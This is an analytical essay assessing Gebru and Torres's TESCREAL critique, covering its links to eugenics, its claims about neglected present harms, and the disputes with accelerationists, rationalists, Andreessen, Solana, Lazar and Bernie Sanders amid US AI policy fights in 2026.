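Gebru and Torres trace all these movements further back, to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres call modern transhumanism a second wave of eugenics, in which people choose to improve themselves or their children rather than the state deciding who may breed. They also argue that eugenic attitudes have survived. In 2002 Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will have more children than others, as an existential risk. More recently, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people that, according to a former effective altruist, deducted points for an IQ of 100.

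Morris's *What is TESCREALism?*, a very favourable review of the paper, still found the links between eugenics and the movements for remaking humanity "underexplored, and maybe strained". He thought that imagining progress comes naturally to people. A historical connection to eugenics also proves little by itself. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", helped found modern statistics, but that doesn't make calculating a correlation eugenic. The scoring system is more damaging because it is evidence of what people in the movement were recently prepared to do. But those people were effective altruists, and the system doesn't show that accelerationists share their attitude.

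### Attention to present harms

The last step in the argument matters most to Gebru. In the paper, she and Torres argue that companies talk about safety to present themselves as humanity's guardians while releasing unsafe products and avoiding responsibility for them. They quote Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. When an interviewer asked him about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once humans are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

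Accelerationists neglect the same harms for a different reason. Tegmark thinks the harms are small compared with extinction, whereas Andreessen thinks worrying about them delays technology that would make everyone better off. The two views are still similar, at least from the point of view of a Kenyan data worker, because both neglect these harms.

It is harder to show that fear of extinction takes attention away from other problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), which names Gebru as a prominent critic, notes that hardly any scholars have rigorously developed the case against the existential risk view. For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11% mentioned harms that affect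 society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and 8 mentioned race.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions. Silva defined ethics research as work on harms to people and groups, and put each paper in only one category, so a paper mainly about discrimination would count as ethics. The 8 papers that mention race are still strikingly few. But growth in one field doesn't show that it took people or money from another, and the study doesn't measure accelerationists.

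Other writers have reached similar conclusions. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, in "Two warring visions of AI" (Prospect, January 2024), argued that people who count only the goals this worldview values can justify projects that worsen racial inequity and damage the environment. Molly White, who writes about the technology industry, also criticized the two camps together in "Effective obfuscation" (Citation Needed), calling effective altruism and e/acc "a thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's old impulses. White's explanation partly competes with Gebru's. If rich investors would want AGI anyway because it might make them richer, the history of the extropians explains their rhetoric more than their actions.

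### Is it one family?

Brennan notes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen "don't agree on much", but accepts much of the grouping. Brennan thinks their quarrel depends on shared assumptions that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is one of the technologies that will decide it, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and equal laws.

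Torres uses almost the same image, placing accelerationism and effective altruism an inch apart on a map of ideologies five feet across, with AI ethics three feet away. Brennan's main objection is that Torres infers a single creed from shared premises, and writes as if anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman. Brennan directs this criticism mostly at Torres, who has written far more on the subject than Gebru. It applies less fully to Gebru, who speaks more loosely of people who are "around" these ideologies.

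Eli Sennesh and James Hughes object more strongly. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (June 2023), they called the bundle a left-wing conspiracy theory that joins incompatible doctrines. They were still asking what was wrong with the acronym in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025). Hughes is a counterexample to part of the grouping, because he is a left-wing transhumanist who wants a different politics from the extropians' libertarianism. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, put the objection more simply on the podcast episode *The deep lore of Lighthaven with Oliver Habryka*. He said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist", and found it odd to be told that he was great friends with them.

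Gebru and Torres can answer that two groups can be related even if they disagree and their members have never met. Catholics and Protestants fought wars over doctrine while sharing most of a Bible, and a historian who studied only one side would miss a lot. Accelerationists and people who fear extinction by AI are related if they share sources and assumptions, and there is good evidence that they share both, especially for Verdon and Yudkowsky.

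But if the bundle is a family tree, nobody can infer what a person believes from their place in it, or blame effective altruists who buy malaria nets for what Verdon says about entropy. Habryka's joke also suggests that cosmism doesn't deserve its own letter in the acronym, and Brennan considers it nearly a synonym for extropianism. Common descent doesn't support Torres's conclusion that the two camps are "equally dangerous" either, because how dangerous each camp is depends on what it would do with power.

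### The American fights of 2026

The handshake at a party that Gebru described hasn't happened. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order described this as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", called the result licensing in practice. Accelerationists had supported Trump because they expected the opposite, and 404 Media's "Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead" mocked them for methodically harming their own cause.

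Some members of Congress want to go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, as Transformer reported in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Neither is law yet. Yudkowsky has long asked for a ban. Verdon puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at "zero or near zero", and most accelerationists oppose any government interference in the race to build AGI, so no law can satisfy both sides. A ban could prevent human extinction if the doomers are right, but if Andreessen is right, it would let people die of diseases that AI could have cured.

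The inch on Torres's map is therefore a misleading guide to policy. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On that question, Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than either is to Andreessen.

Fear of extinction by AI is also no longer confined to the movements Gebru groups together. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern neural networks, came to it through his own research, not through the extropians' mailing list. Bernie Sanders, who shares the fear, is a democratic socialist and so is unlikely to have inherited it from a libertarian movement. Gebru's account explains how the argument between doomers and accelerationists began better than it explains who takes part in it now.

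She still has a point about what the argument leaves out. Checking a model for catastrophic dangers before its release doesn't raise the wages of the people who label its training data or pay the illustrators whose work went into it. One of the drafts in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, comes a little closer to her concerns because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

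## How did accelerationists and other critics answer her online?

Accelerationists have mostly not replied to Gebru. She has no documented debate with Andreessen or Verdon, and no known post from the days just after Andreessen published the manifesto. The longest reply to her from someone sympathetic to the tech industry came six months before the manifesto. By 2026, her most visible dispute was with people on the left.

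### An early insult and a defence of e/acc

Gebru's earliest known comment on e/acc is a tweet: "These [people] are absolutely bonkers." She added, "Their fanaticism + god complex is exhausting." The New Atlantis quoted her in its Winter 2024 issue among the reactions to Jezos's May 2022 announcement, but gave no date, so she may have written it later. The tweet contains no argument. Nadia Asparouhova, who wrote the article, doesn't respond to it, but remarks that e/acc is growing despite such criticism and explains why.

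Asparouhova's explanation is mostly about morale. After the 2016 election, politicians blamed tech companies for helping Donald Trump win, and people who had thought they were improving the world began to feel ashamed of their work. Jezos, an engineer at a large company, thought the whole system told engineers they were bad. He wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes". Asparouhova admits that e/acc has no programme, but she thinks it helped the industry recover its confidence. She also points out that its founders say they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which bayeslord called "reliability engineering".

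This is a reasonable account of why e/acc appealed to engineers. It is weaker as a defence of the movement, because many of the projects Asparouhova admires, such as a fund for carbon removal and a think tank on science policy, don't belong to e/acc. She also writes that people in AI became cautious "before any demonstrable harm has been done", but *Gender Shades* had already demonstrated harm in 2018.

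Asparouhova's best story about the industry's old naivety is one Gebru could have told. In 2013 a New York programmer offered a homeless man either $100 or a laptop, three programming books and daily lessons. The man chose the lessons, and the two built a ridesharing app together. Two years later the man was still homeless and no longer coding.

### The Pirate Wires essay

In early April 2023, Mike Solana published *Robots are Racist*, an essay attacking a talk in which Gebru had connected AGI with eugenics, in his technology newsletter Pirate Wires. The Future of Life Institute had just released its letter calling for a pause, and Yudkowsky had called in TIME for a halt to AI development, enforced if necessary by bombing data centres.

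Much of Solana's essay is abuse, though it also contains real arguments. He writes that Gebru "doesn't actually care about AI" but only about attention, predicts another "glamorous photoshoot" for her, and accuses her of lying about how she left Google. He translates her view as "People who want to build AGI are basically Nazis". That wording is his, and it differs from her claim that the movement has roots in eugenics.

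His main factual charge is that Gebru described Bostrom, Musk, Thiel and Yudkowsky as obsessed with building AGI, when they had spent their careers warning about it. He is right about Bostrom, who compared humanity to children playing with a bomb, and about what Yudkowsky believed by 2023. But Musk and Thiel had both helped start AGI companies.

Solana also asked why someone who wants people to stop building AGI would attack a letter calling for a pause. He answered that she was jealous of the signatories. A simpler explanation is that she rejected their reasons. The signatories asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which would have done nothing for people existing systems were already harming. Still, a pause would have given her part of what she wanted, so it was fair for Solana to ask why that wasn't enough.

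He sees another contradiction in her treating AGI both as a marketing ploy and as something too dangerous to build, but those claims are compatible. If a company advertises a chatbot as all-knowing, a patient may trust what it says about drug doses, so the exaggeration adds to the danger. Gebru also argues that nobody can test a system meant for every purpose, which applies even if the system isn't superintelligent.

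In the talk, Gebru praised Lesan, a small translation company, and said such companies couldn't get funding. One of Solana's complaints is that she didn't disclose that she was Lesan's partner. If that's right, she should have, though the omission doesn't affect her point about translation. Solana agrees with her that Facebook had overstated what its software could do, which handled several Ethiopian languages badly.

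He concedes more than his tone suggests. He agrees that deepfake pornography is a problem and that people shouldn't hand their critical thinking to a supposedly all-knowing machine. He also accepts, in a couple of sentences, that if OpenAI succeeded in replacing everything, power would probably be more centralised than ever before, which is close to Gebru's main argument against the industry.

### Andreessen's profile and his block

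Andreessen came closest to replying when he used the word "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. In June 2023, Torres quoted the full description as "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList", alongside a label calling him an AI accelerationist. Gebru was often using the acronym TESCREAL on social media at the time.

He was probably both mocking the word and accepting it as a fairly good description of himself. Its inventors meant it as criticism, and people online often adopt an opponent's insult as a joke. But he put it next to a sincere description, and Torres quotes him hoping that AI will augment human intelligence and make interstellar travel possible.

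The profile doesn't show how much of the bundle Andreessen believes, partly because Torres's article defines a "TESCREAList" both as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies and as anyone "linked to more than one". Andreessen easily meets the looser definition, but little in the manifesto suggests that he meets the stricter one.

On DAIR's podcast in April 2024, Hanna read out the manifesto's invitation to name a real-world problem for technology to solve. Gebru replied that she couldn't ask Andreessen because "he's blocked me on Twitter". She didn't say when or why he had done it.

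The block may have had little to do with her in particular. According to the Wikipedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen also blocked Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed him earlier in 2023, after Patel published counterarguments to the manifesto. Blocking someone is somewhat at odds with calling oneself an "embracer of variance", though it isn't censorship.

Gebru told Duran in November 2026 that she had asked Elon Musk in 2015, when he was warning about AI, whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. She said he replied that climate change wouldn't kill every single human, whereas AI could.

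### Lazar, Torres and the "apocalypse cult"

Andreessen has been much more willing to fight the doomers. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that the suspect had written online about his fear that AI would cause human extinction. Yudkowsky and most people in AI safety condemned the violence. Andreessen posted a photograph of Charles Manson the same day and wrote that those who preach for an "apocalypse cult" are responsible for what their followers do.

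Gebru uses similar language about the doomers, but also about accelerationists. In November 2023 Le Monde reported that she had likened the conflict between the two camps to a "secular religion selling AGI enabled utopia and apocalypse".

In an email to Religion News Service, Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence at the Australian National University, called TESCREAL "highly polemical" and said it ignored other strands in the history of AI. He added that if few scholars had seriously engaged with it, this was because Gebru and Torres use "social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them". Torres replied that the idea was "relatively new" and that people were using it with "growing frequency". Torres also said that whether it was polemical was "in the eye of the beholder", and that there was good reason to be "a bit upset" about a movement so powerful and, in Torres's view,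 often racist.

Torres defends the tone but doesn't answer Lazar's best point, which is about history. Researchers were trying to build general problem solvers in the 1950s, decades before the extropians, so the bundle can't be the only explanation for the ambition to build AGI. The term's growing use isn't an answer to Lazar either, since a popular term can still be misleading.

Lazar's complaint about social media is harder to judge. The article gives no examples from him, and several critics have published detailed objections to TESCREAL anyway. But if other scholars decided that a public quarrel wasn't worth the trouble, there would be no record of it. If he is right, that would explain why few people criticise the theory in print, but it wouldn't show that the theory is false.

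Ozy Brennan, interviewed for the same article, partly confirmed Gebru's joke that the camps would talk things over at a party. Brennan, part of the rationalist and effective altruist scene around San Francisco, regularly goes to parties where half the guests think the other half is "driving humanity extinct". But the people Brennan described were friends who work at Anthropic and others who think Anthropic is part of the problem. Brennan still objected to being grouped with Andreessen, who expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did.

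### Bernie Sanders

By late March 2026, Gebru was also arguing with supporters of Senator Bernie Sanders. She had shared his video about AI and privacy on X with the comment "at this point, Bernie's job seems to be lobbying for Anthropic." On Mastodon, she wrote that his supporters "came for me". She agreed that privacy was "a real problem", but said people were falling for a long-running "corporate psyop", meaning a campaign to manipulate them.

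Sanders then hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI", with Max Tegmark among the speakers. Emily Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, a 4 May episode of DAIR's podcast, treated the panel as the latest stage of his "descent into doomerism". Gebru made a similar criticism on 12 May, according to Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Critiques TESCREAL Narratives* (2026), arguing that describing AI as either a god or a devil helps companies market it as a super brain. The site's paraphrase is a poor guide to her exact words, but the argument matches what she said in interviews that autumn.

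Sanders didn't change his position. When he proposed his ban on 3 September, he said a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future, Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

A lobbyist for Anthropic would be unlikely to ask Congress to stop the company's main business. Sanders also doesn't fit the pattern Gebru described to Duran, in which rich men promise utopia if "the good guys" control AI and apocalypse if anyone else does, because he doesn't want any company to build superintelligence. His video on privacy also shows that someone can fear extinction without ignoring present harms.

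Gebru's more serious argument is that the companies benefit from the fear, whatever Sanders intends. If a senator says AI might end the world, investors may conclude that it is very powerful, and a bill that never passes does the companies little harm. In her October interview with Democracy Now!, she said "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. She accused tech leaders of lobbying to police themselves so that nobody could hold them "liable through existing laws".

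That may describe some executives, but her account of their motives is hard to test. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been amplifying the danger ahead of their stock market listings, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to list. If both listing and not listing support her theory, it is difficult to say what would count against it. Gebru's co-author Torres also complicates the argument by telling Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race to AGI would eliminate our species, a warning that would itself advertise AI companies if Gebru is right.

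Other people on the left have defended Sanders. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips rejects the charge of "criti-hype", the idea that critics who exaggerate AI's power end up helping Big Tech. Phillips thinks the hype and the danger are both real, and wants organised labour and state regulation to confront the danger together. The distinction is sound, because a warning can be true even if companies profit from it.

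Gebru and Sanders could also support some of the same measures. Courts could hold AI companies liable under existing law for the harms she lists while Congress debated his ban.
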